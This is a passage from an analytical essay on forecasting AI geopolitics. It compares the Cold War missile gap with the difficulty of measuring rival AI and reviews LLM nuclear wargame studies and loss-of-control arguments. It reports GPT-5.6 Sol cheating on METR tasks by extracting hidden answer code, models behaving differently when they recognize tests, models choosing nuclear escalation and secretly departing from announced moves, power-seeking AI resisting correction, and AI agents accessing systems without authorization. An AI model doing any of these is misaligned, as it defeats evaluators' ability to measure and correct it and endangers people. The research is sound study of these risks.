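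Satellites largely settled the question. The first fully successful flight of the Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In their next major revision, in September 1961, the agencies lowered their estimate of current launchers to between 10 and 25, although they thought they had good coverage of only a little more than half of the areas where launchers were most likely to be (State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961).

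Partial photographic coverage can rule out a large force but not a small one. If the Soviets had scattered ten launch complexes at random, photographs of half the area would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing all ten (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). With only two complexes, the chance of missing both would have been 1 in 4.

The September estimate also predicted 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. Analysts could now forecast nearly two years ahead because a launch site took about that long to build. The Air Force still disagreed and predicted about 250.

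### What rivals can see of AI

Data centres are AI's closest equivalent to launch sites. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Miles Brundage points out that a few companies, such as Nvidia and Taiwan's TSMC, dominate the supply of advanced chips, and that large data centres are expensive and conspicuous and use a lot of electricity. Governments can therefore make informed estimates of how much computing power a rival has.

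| Evidence | What a rival can learn from it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | Roughly how much computing power a country could have | Smuggled chips, and chips its companies rent abroad |
| Data centres and power use | Where the computing happens, and on what scale | Who controls it and what it is for |
| Published benchmarks | How a model did on particular tests | How it would do with other tools or on real work |
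| Released models | What the public version can do | What the developer has blocked or kept for itself |

Computing power limits what a country can do but does not determine it. Brundage discusses a scheme in which countries account for how they use most of their chips, leaving only a small amount of "dark compute". Suppose that training a leading model takes 100,000 chips three months, and that a country with a million chips accounts for 95% of them. The other 50,000 could train such a model in six months, or in three if the country's researchers secretly found a method that needed half as much computing. An inspector could count every chip without learning of the new method.

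Unreleased systems are also hard to judge from outside. Brundage reports that companies used to hold finished models back for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers only days or weeks before release. He treats the shorter delay as evidence of corner-cutting. It also makes public models a more up-to-date guide to what companies have, though this would change if a government kept the best models for itself.

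Military use is probably the hardest to see. Brundage doubts that anyone could tell from outside whether a data centre was doing civilian or military work. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that checking would require inspections intrusive enough to expose a country's military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognizable, for example by using distinct hardware. That could reassure rivals about the systems a government declares, though a government could still hide others.

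### One model, several scores

Full access to a rival's model might not settle how capable it is. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced AI, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's help, including access to the model's raw reasoning. METR measures a model's "time horizon". A model with a two-hour time horizon completes about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR usually counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Excluding these attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

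The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons doubled every four months, that gap would equal about 18 months of progress, far more than the four-month lag that Epoch AI estimates for the best open models. The choice of figure also affects which developer appears to be ahead. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the 11.3-hour figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both made by Anthropic.

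The most useful figure depends on the purpose. An employer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure, but a spy agency might see it as skill at finding weaknesses in software.

METR relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models. That was reasonable, but a trend is least useful for detecting a sudden breakthrough, which is what governments fear most. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but a suspicious Chinese government might not believe that.

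Another problem is that a model's score can depend heavily on the test set-up. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test consists of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another. The first set-up, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The second used OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long conversations. Astra still scored 96.7% in the second set-up with its reasoning setting turned off.

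Even a developer can mismeasure its own model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes the company's puzzlement at Sol's low scores before it found the two settings.

Such scores are easy to misuse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard set-up. On that set-up, Astra scored 62.7%. People made a similar mistake during the missile gap, when they compared the missiles the Soviets might build with those the Americans planned to build.

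ARC Prize considers both of Astra's scores valid measures of different things. A government preparing for a conflict would want to know how well a rival's AI performs in its best set-up, which the rival has good reason to hide. The government could infer little about military strength even from a perfect score, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals.

AI capability has no single true value, because it depends on the task, the tools and how much computing the user can afford. By contrast, better photographs improved estimates of Soviet launchers because there was a definite number to count.

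### Kreps and Brundage on speed

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues that uncertainty about AI is more dangerous than AGI itself. Before AGI arrives, governments can't tell what capabilities or intentions their rivals have, which worsens the security dilemma and may tempt them to strike first. The longer this period lasts, the more chances there are for a mistake. She therefore thinks fast progress could make the world safer if rivals can observe it. Once AGI arrives, governments could use it to forecast the effects of a blockade or sanctions, and rivals with similar forecasts would misunderstand each other less.

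Brundage reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that competition rewards whoever moves first, so companies and governments neglect safety and security. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies in 2025 that allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did. During the Cold War, the superpowers had years to develop hotlines and a shared understanding of deterrence. With AI, he writes, the strategic situation could change within weeks or months, and a government that believed its nuclear deterrent was about to become useless might attack on incomplete information.

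Kreps's argument for shortening the uncertain period works only if the yearly risk of war rises by a smaller factor than the period shrinks, and if the danger falls once AGI arrives. For example, a twenty-year period with a 2% risk of war each year carries a total risk of about 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰). Shortening the period to five years cuts this to about 10% if the yearly risk stays the same. But if rushing raises the yearly risk to 8%, the total is about 34% (1 − 0.92⁵), roughly the same as over twenty years.

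Kreps and Brundage disagree more about what competition does to safety and openness than about how much rivals can see now. Kreps assumes "moderate" transparency, enough for rivals to follow test results and computing power, and Brundage expects an "intermediate" degree by default. Both favour tracking computing power. Kreps concedes that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't.

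Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage expects AI that can do nearly all valuable computer work in 2027. If Brundage is right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and Kreps's argument gives little reason to speed up. His timetable has already slipped, though. He thought AI would probably be superhuman at nearly all coding by the end of 2025, but METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released that November, had a time horizon of only 2 hours 42 minutes.

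The hope that AGI will forecast crises well is the weakest part of Kreps's case. James Fearon argues in the same collection that wars have too many interacting causes for even a superintelligence to predict them individually. And no one can collect test data on a war that has never happened.

The missile gap partly supports Kreps, because ignorance about Soviet missiles helped push the United States into funding about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. But tensions did not ease when the information improved. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, told the broadcaster WGBH that by early 1961 he and his colleagues had concluded that the gap was in America's favour, and he announced American superiority in a speech that October. A year later the Soviets were installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and many historians think Khrushchev was partly trying to make up for the weakness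 that Washington had exposed. Kreps lists the Cuban crisis among the results of uncertainty, but by then the Americans had a fairly good count of Soviet ICBMs and had instead misjudged what Khrushchev was willing to do.

So far, rapid progress has not made AI easier to measure. The upper end of METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about five times the lower end (75 to 350 minutes). For Sol, the upper end was eight times the lower, even under METR's usual rule. This supports Brundage's view, though two models are a small sample and cheating caused part of the measurement difficulty. But OpenAI told METR about misbehaviour by its models inside the company, so fierce competition had not ended disclosure.

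Researchers could get better evidence by asking analysts in each country to predict how the other's next leading models will perform, then scoring the predictions after release. Kreps's case would be stronger if the analysts' errors shrank as progress sped up. Brundage's would be stronger if the errors grew, if outside testers got less time as the race tightened, or if serious accidents became more frequent. It is harder to test in advance whether AGI would calm a crisis. One early sign would be Washington and Beijing running separate AI forecasts of the same crisis, getting similar answers and changing their plans because of them.

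## The assumption that humans decide

A mistaken estimate of a rival's AI can start a war only if someone acts on it, and IR theorists have always assumed that humans decide whether to act. They disagree about how people decide, so AI affects some of their theories more than others.

### Four models of the decision-maker

When a warning system reports that a rival may be preparing to attack, most realists and many institutionalists treat the state as a single rational actor that compares striking, waiting and negotiating, and picks the best option. They assume only that governments respond sensibly to large changes in what they stand to gain or lose, not that they are perfectly rational.

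Robert Jervis started with how leaders think. People tend to interpret ambiguous evidence to fit what they already believe, so a leader who expects aggression will see it in an unclear warning. The overconfidence that Friedman measured among security officials is a related error.

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison also described the state as a set of organizations with their own routines and interests. On this view, the response to the warning might be a compromise between agencies, or whatever plan the armed forces had ready. Allison argued that Soviet units didn't camouflage their missile sites in Cuba because they built them the way they built sites at home.

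Constructivists see leaders as members of a community with shared norms. Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that fear of retaliation can't fully explain why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945, and that leaders also came to see using them as wrong. Leaders who share such a norm might never discuss some responses to the warning.

AI could change who decides by advising leaders, by acting on authority they give it, or by acting outside their control.

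### AI that advises leaders

Armed forces already use AI for advice and analysis. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reported in 2026 that most parts of the American military used Claude every day, together with Maven, a Pentagon system for analysing intelligence. AI's influence on the largest decisions is less clear. Tong Zhao of Princeton University, quoted in Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, says that major powers use AI in wargames but that its role in their actual military decisions is uncertain.

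Defenders of the existing theories can reply that people still authorize force. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. If leaders do choose, all four models still apply. An analyst following Allison would count AI as another adviser and expect agencies to fight over which AI system the president consults.

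The reply is weaker if leaders approve whatever the system recommends. Suppose, with invented figures, that leaders on their own would threaten to use nuclear weapons in 2% of serious crises, and that their AI recommends a threat in 15%. If they follow the AI without much thought in one crisis out of five, the rate rises to 4.6% (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 15%), even though a person authorized every threat. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current systems could amplify leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm them with information. Zhao expects planners to rely on AI most when they have very little time.

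To test what advice leaders might get, Jensen and colleagues gave eight language models from American and Chinese developers 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. The models had to choose an action from a fixed list to recommend to a named country. Each model answered every version of every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Random answers would have given 40%, because two of the five options were nuclear. Both models are Chinese, so the developer's nationality doesn't explain the gap between them. Almost all of GLM's nuclear answers were threats. Gemini recommended actual use more often than any other model (1.9% of answers), but it also had the highest share of answers recommending no escalation (58%).

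The advice was also unstable. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. A leader who asks once, in one language, would not see this variation. The variation is also a problem for Kreps's hope that rivals with similar AI forecasts of a crisis would misunderstand each other less.

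The best comparison with people uses much older models. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advise an American president during a crisis with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated similar teams. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o only 9, so the newer models resembled people less. (With so few human teams, the test would miss small differences.)

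The experts were often aggressive too. Teams that de-escalated in the first stage still chose aggressive actions in the second 65% of the time, compared with 73 to 86% for the models. But the models' choices did not change significantly when Lamparth and colleagues described every simulated player as a strict pacifist or as an "aggressive sociopath". This failure to imitate particular kinds of people is discouraging for anyone who wants to use such a model to predict how a certain leader would react.

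### AI with authority to act

A government might let AI act without human approval, most likely because it fears having no time to decide. Rendall and colleagues point to a precedent in the Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching retaliation even if an attack had killed the leadership. They think automation may appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

The rational-actor model can explain why a state might automate nuclear retaliation. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear bargaining, argued that a threat is more believable if the person making it can't back down. His argument still applies when a machine controls the launch, and may apply even more strongly. But the risk of an accident also remains and may grow, and even a small yearly chance of launching on a false alarm adds up over decades.

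Bureaucratic politics would also continue, but at an earlier stage, when officials choose the system and write its instructions. They could easily get the instructions wrong. In Lamparth and colleagues' wargame, the president's priorities were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Adding these priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels.

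The closest evidence on delegation comes from experiments in which AI plays the state. Lamparth and colleagues cite research finding that early American efforts to replace human wargamers with computer models made play more "rational" but also led to more nuclear use. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), the first well-known study with language models, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Some began arms races, and a few games ended in nuclear use.

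*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a more elaborate version with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models led rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The thirty options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game randomly replaced some moves with more violent ones, and only the side whose move was replaced was told it was an accident.

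Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for 21 games in all. Twelve games had a deadline. The win columns below leave out the games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened an all-out strike | Reached all-out nuclear war | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
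| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times the game's accident rule pushed GPT-5.2's moves to the top of the scale.

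The nuclear taboo did worst, because the models, Claude and Gemini in particular, discussed tactical nuclear weapons as a useful tool. They still treated all-out war as a separate and far more serious step. They therefore seem to have had a limit, but a much higher one than people have kept to since 1945.

Payne also thinks the results challenge structural realism, because the same situation turned out differently with different players. In one scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of all-out nuclear war in a 16-turn game, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. This is a serious problem for anyone forecasting a particular crisis between automated systems, who would need to know which models were involved, but less of one for Waltz, who never claimed to predict how a single crisis would go.

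Payne's evidence for power-transition theory is weak. He cites models playing a rising power that talked about seizing a chance that might not return, but the scenario already included a warning that the opportunity might not come again.

Jervis's account of biased leaders did better. GPT-5.2 repeatedly expected more restraint than its opponents showed, and Claude mistook GPT-5.2's caution for weakness just before losing to it. Models trained on human records may reproduce such human errors, which is a second reply to the claim that AI makes existing theories obsolete. Rendall and colleagues quote James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, on the danger of "baking the biases of states and designers" into weapons. If he is right, theories of misperception will still be useful after people hand decisions over to AI.

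The reply has limits, since a model can learn from what people wrote without learning what restrained them. Cold War strategists wrote extensively about fighting with tactical nuclear weapons, and Payne suggests that the models may have learned their reasoning without the fear that Kennedy and Khrushchev felt during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis. Rendall and colleagues also cite the argument that an AI built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in that crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

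### How far the games bear on real decisions

Payne's 95% is not an estimate of how often AI would use nuclear weapons in a real crisis. The side that escalated more gained territory, and a side with enough territory won, so conceding made a side less likely to win. Human players might also have escalated under these rules, but no people played the game. Jacobs wrongly reported in the press that models chose unintended escalation in 86% of games, when the game inserted these accidents at random.

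The length of the games also matters. They averaged about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move independently carried the 1.9% chance of nuclear use that Jensen and colleagues found for Gemini, about 45% of games would include nuclear use (1 − 0.981³¹). So a model that rarely recommends a nuclear strike when asked once could still often recommend one at some point in a long crisis.

Researchers can't yet separate the possible causes of AI escalation, such as training data, safety training and the design of the game. League and Dawson (2026), who also ran a wargame between two AI-led nuclear powers, admit in the subtitle of *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that they don't know. Models can also often recognize a test, and Rendall and colleagues note that models sometimes behave differently when they do. A model that recognizes a wargame may simply play to win, and it might be either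 more careful or less careful in a real crisis.

The games are better evidence that small changes in a situation can reverse a model's behaviour. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A government that tested it only in crises without a deadline would have thought it safe. Newer models have replaced all three that Payne tested, and they may behave differently.

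### AI outside human control

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence carries three dangers. A state's rival may overtake it, or the race may trigger a war. Both are familiar from past arms races, and realists have written about them at length. The third, that people lose control of AI altogether, is new, and Rendall and colleagues call any analysis that ignores it "drastically incomplete".

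The argument starts with how developers train AI. Developers reward a system for behaving well, but many goals could produce the same good behaviour in training, and some might lead to very different behaviour later. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more power and resources and isn't switched off. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals would therefore have reason to seek power and resist correction, even if it wished people no harm.

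Racing makes this more likely because it encourages secrecy and the corner-cutting that Brundage warns about. It also lets the least cautious developer decide for everyone. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one does is about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵).

Parts of realism would still apply if humans lost control of AI. Rendall and colleagues observe that the argument that AI will seek power resembles the realist argument about states. They also describe a security dilemma in which people fear that AI is gaining the upper hand, AI expects to be shut down, and each side has a reason to strike first. But a superintelligence might become the common government that realists assume the world lacks. Institutionalists would have to explain why it needed anything from people, and constructivists would have to explain why it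 would share human norms.

Even if people still authorize force, AI can act without a human decision. In 2026, AI agents accessed external computer systems without authorization. This does not show that people would be unable to stop such actions.

The likelihood of a loss of control is hard to estimate. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers gave at least a 50% chance of power-seeking AI by 2043, but such a system would not necessarily escape control. They also quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that the danger is large or that it doesn't exist.

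Even an uncertain danger can change what a rational state should do. Suppose winning the race and keeping control of the AI is worth 100, coming second is worth 0, and losing control is worth −500. If the winner has a 10% chance of losing control, winning is worth 40 on average (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500). If the chance is 20%, winning is worth −20, and a state would do better to come second, provided the rival kept control of its own AI. Leaders who think coming second would be a catastrophe will accept a much higher risk. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials who reason this way could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control.

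Forecasts of which state will dominate the world after superintelligence are therefore incomplete, because they leave out the possibility that no state will. This omission matters much less for a forecast of whether Washington will relax its chip controls next year, except that leaders who come to fear losing control of AI may change their policies long before that could happen.

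## Whether AI is without precedent

A loss of control to AI would be new in world politics. Some writers treat AI itself as one of a kind, which would make theories built on past rivalries a poor guide to it. In *Analytical Frameworks and the Geopolitics of AI*, Payne, Watts and colleagues (2024) ask whether scholars need to rethink international relations or whether the hype will fade. Ingvild Bode, who reviewed research on the subject for the RUSI Journal in 2024, found that much of it still relies on established concepts.

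### The argument and its last step

The argument that AI is without precedent has four premises. AI is general-purpose, so it could affect weapons, research and the whole economy at once. It may speed up its own improvement. Unlike earlier technologies, it can act without someone using it. No past case combines these features. The conclusion is that theories fitted to past cases don't transfer to AI.

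Each feature has a partial precedent.

| Feature | Closest precedent | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | Steam power, electricity, computers | One technology that could do most mental work |
| Speeds its own improvement | Machine tools that make better machine tools; computers that help to design chips | Research that continues with little human work |
| Can act | Privateers and trading companies that fought on a state's behalf | An agent that people can copy but may not understand |

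The evidence for self-improvement is real but limited. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.3-Codex helped to engineer itself. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecasts that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading American lab will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems. But a hundred times as many workers won't do research a hundred times faster if they all need the same chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also found that these feedback loops were not yet self-sustaining in September 2026, which is another reason not to treat this premise as established.

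RAND's *AI and Geopolitics* predicts that people organized in nation-states will have to work with AI-enabled machines as "another set of actors". States have dealt with unusual actors before, such as the English East India Company, which had its own army and conquered much of India, often without instructions from London. Theorists can therefore start from what they know about agents whose interests differ from their employers', but nobody knows whether that knowledge would still help if the agent were far more capable than its employer. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, sets aside the possibility of AI starting wars by itself, which he considers unlikely and avoidable in the near term.

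The premise that no past case combines all three features is probably true, but any case is unique if the list of features is long enough. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible combinations (2¹⁰), and Clauset's data include only 95 wars, so most of them don't appear there. The argument about AI uses only three features, which give eight combinations, so the lack of a match is more informative, but it still doesn't show that the combination matters.

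The conclusion doesn't follow even if all four premises are true, because a mechanism can still operate in a new case if its conditions hold. The conditions for a preventive war, such as a visible shift in power and distrust of the rival's promises, don't depend on a particular technology. Nuclear weapons were without precedent in 1945, yet some Americans soon proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it caught up, for the same reasons that earlier governments had considered preventive wars. Other mechanisms depend on conditions that AI might remove. Balancing, for example, requires time to build weapons. A forecaster therefore has to check each mechanism separately.

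### Jervis's question in 1991

Robert Jervis asked an earlier version of this question in "The Future of World Politics: Will It Resemble the Past?" (1991), written as the Cold War was ending. He contrasted the view that history repeats in cycles with the view that it moves like an arrow, so that some changes are permanent. He noted that even a generalization that had always held would be a poor guide if the conditions it depended on had disappeared.

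Jervis then looked at which conditions had changed, and for whom. Among the rich democracies, war had become much more costly, conquest had become less profitable, and people had come to value war and national glory less. He therefore doubted Mearsheimer's forecast that western Europe would return to its old rivalries, but he expected politics in much of the rest of the world to look more like the past. No world government had appeared, so the security dilemma could still operate.

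Jervis returned to the subject in a 2001 lecture, published as *Theories of War in an Era of Leading-Power Peace* (2004). He said that the United States, western Europe and Japan formed a "security community", the political scientist Karl Deutsch's term for a group of countries among which war is unthinkable. None of them has fought another since. But "unthinkable" now seems slightly too strong, because in January 2025 Donald Trump refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, an American ally. Russia's invasion of Ukraine fits Jervis's expectation that older patterns would persist outside the community.

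China is also outside the security community. Of the three changes Jervis identified in 1991, the greater destructiveness of war clearly applies to the United States and China, since both have nuclear weapons. Both would also gain little from conquest, but they share few political values. His approach suggests asking, for example, whether AI could make war less damaging for an attacker or make dominance more rewarding. If it could do either, that would be a reason to expect relations between these two countries to change, even if relations within the security community stayed the same.

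Scholars also thought some developments before AI were too new for their theories. In *The Future of International Relations Theory?*, Drezner describes similar claims about environmental change, globalization and the "polycrisis", a set of crises that feed one another. In each case, proponents argue that connections have become so dense that the world no longer settles into any equilibrium. Drezner wonders whether scholars will need AI to model such a world, though he admits he doesn't really think he is right.

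### Three cases for continuity

James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Mueller, argues that AGI would not undo nuclear deterrence. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, a determined great power could have conquered such a country unless another great power protected it. Now that North Korea has nuclear weapons, nobody can safely invade it. Fearon compares older conflicts between major powers to wrestling matches, in which strength and skill decide the outcome. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger one. AGI could greatly increase a state's strength and skill without helping it much in this kind of bidding.

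Fearon considers how AGI might change this. If it could hack into the systems that control nuclear weapons, states could isolate those systems further from outside networks. If it could build a perfect missile defence, a rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country, as gangs smuggle drugs. Fearon has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash the officers in charge, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five worst problems. He calls this sort of exchange "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If an analyst can credit AGI with any power that physics allows, no policy offers protection. Racing to build AGI would also make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

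Suppose a disarming strike has to destroy 200 weapons, and each attempt independently succeeds 99% of the time. The chance of destroying all 200 is only about 13% (0.99²⁰⁰). If AGI raised the success rate to 99.9%, the chance would rise to about 82%. So complexity alone does not fully support Fearon's view. He also needs his other two points, that the attacker could never test whether the 99.9% was accurate and that the defender could keep adding decoys and hiding places.

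Fearon's argument covers only states with secure nuclear forces. AGI could still help an attacker take territory from a country without them, for example in the opening of a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Fearon thinks AGI would generally favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves by crossing ground. But defenders also need time, because some countermeasures, such as more submarines, take years to build. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that pursue their own ends, so his chapter doesn't address the premise that AI can act.

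Fearon's main worries about AGI are terrorism, laboratory accidents and propaganda. If AGI let anyone make a deadly and infectious pathogen, and only one person in 100 million wanted to release it, there would be about 80 such people worldwide. Theories about the balance of power among states are little help in forecasting what those people would do.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI is normal in the same sense as other important technologies, such as electricity and the internet. The essay distinguishes the invention of a method from its development into products and the spread of those products through society. In slides for a World Bank talk of the same name, Narayanan stresses the big gap between models and products, and points out that tests of a model don't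 show whether a product is useful. If he is right, a country with the best models may wait years before it gains much power from them. The essay also distinguishes capability from power. According to a summary by the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organizations to keep control of advanced AI, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising it.

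*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes six claims in *AI as Normal Technology*, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. Military evidence partly supports the critics. In Ukraine, drones went from causing few casualties to causing most of them within three years, because an army that waited for perfect safety would have lost soldiers in the meantime. Small drones are much simpler than AGI, but a government that feared defeat might take similar risks with AI. Even if AI is a normal technology, that shouldn't reassure anyone about war. The Industrial Revolution would count as normal, and it helped Britain defeat China in the First Opium War.

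In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Jon Lindsay compares hype about AGI from technologists, industry and government to religious prophecies of the end of the world. One of his examples is a book on AI by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt, Craig Mundie and Eleanor Runde. He accuses them of claiming that AI will bring both order and chaos, and both certainty and ignorance, and points out that any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

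The passages Lindsay quotes do not strictly contradict each other, since AI could make weapons more precise and intelligence reports less trustworthy at the same time. His complaint is a fairer criticism of writers who use the strangeness of AI to support whatever outcome they already expected.

Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. He defines AGI as a single system that exceeds human abilities in all areas, and follows the philosopher John Haugeland in thinking that computers "don't give a damn". He concludes that armies will still need people to judge what a war is for. But a system doesn't have to care about anything to find flaws in a rival's software, and governments could panic over a system well short of Lindsay's definition. His estimate is also extremely confident. If "approximately zero" means 0.1% and AGI arrived by 2041, his logarithmic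 score (lower is better) would be 6.9, compared with 1.6 for someone who said 20%. If AGI didn't arrive by then, the scores would be 0.001 and 0.22.

Lindsay does see dangers, including leaders who expect too much from AI, long wars that it fails to win, and a financial crisis when investors lose faith. Jervis and Allison would have recognized the first two. Lindsay also says that AI companies and defence contractors profit from frightening stories about AGI. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a forum post, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Both claims may be correct, but neither helps to settle who is right about AI.

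### Whether one factor makes forecasting easier

Researchers who modelled the geopolitics of AI development in 2025 hold that rapid progress should make forecasting easier, because access to AI capabilities would outweigh every other factor. They argue that once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI will also improve it fastest, so its lead can only grow until no rival can resist it. They expect one of three outcomes: a trailing superpower attacks while it still can, people lose control of AI, or the leader dominates the world. Smaller states can do little except ally themselves with a superpower and hope it wins, and even then they would lose their autonomy. The researchers agree that the future becomes harder to predict if progress stalls before AI can automate research.

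Having fewer possible outcomes doesn't make it easier to tell which one will happen. A coin toss has only two, but nobody can reliably predict it. In this model, whether the result is war, loss of control or dominance depends on at least three factors: who is ahead, whether rivals can see the leader's progress, and whether the leader can control its AI.

A dominant factor also has to be measurable. If the United States appears to be four months ahead, but the estimate has a standard error of six months, there is about a 25% chance that China is ahead. A mistake of this size might not matter much in an ordinary rivalry, but it reverses the forecast if the leader takes everything.

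Other analysts doubt that there is a single race. RAND (2026) describes a "pentathlon" of five, including races to develop AGI, to gain military power from AI and to adopt AI across the economy. A country could be first to develop AGI but still lose the race to adopt AI. Leicht, in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, finds that each superpower is divided internally over what winning would mean, and that military victory is only one of three competing answers. A government that wants economic growth might not attack a rival that is about to build a better AI system, even if the 2025 model implies that it should.

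The model also does not support the claim that old theories fail to transfer. In it, war breaks out for the reasons given in the familiar theory of preventive war, and smaller states seek alliances of a kind common in past conflicts. Even people who expect AI to transform world politics rely on mechanisms scholars learned from earlier cases.

### What novelty does to a forecast

Novelty is a reason to trust old base rates less and to spread probability over more outcomes. For example, a forecaster might start with the invented 2% chance of a preventive attack on the leading AI state within ten years. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that the old mechanisms carry over unchanged, a 15% chance that AI raises the probability of an attack to 12%, and a 15% chance that AI lowers it to 0.5%, her forecast becomes about 3.3% (0.7 × 2% + 0.15 × 12% + 0.15 × 0.5%).

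The 2% forecast rises because it has much more room to go up than down. The same reasoning lowers forecasts that start near certainty. Someone who is 95% sure that nuclear deterrence between Washington and Beijing will hold until 2036 might see a 20% chance that AI weakens it, in which case he would be only 80% sure. His forecast should then be 92% (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80%). Both changes are modest, and neither forecaster has reason to move to 50%.

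Forecasts of quantities should cover a wider range than past cases do. In the power shifts examined earlier, when both economies were growing, the ratio of one country's output to the other's took 8 to 68 years to double. A forecaster who takes explosive growth seriously should extend the lower end of that range to about 2 years, but has no reason to reduce the upper end.

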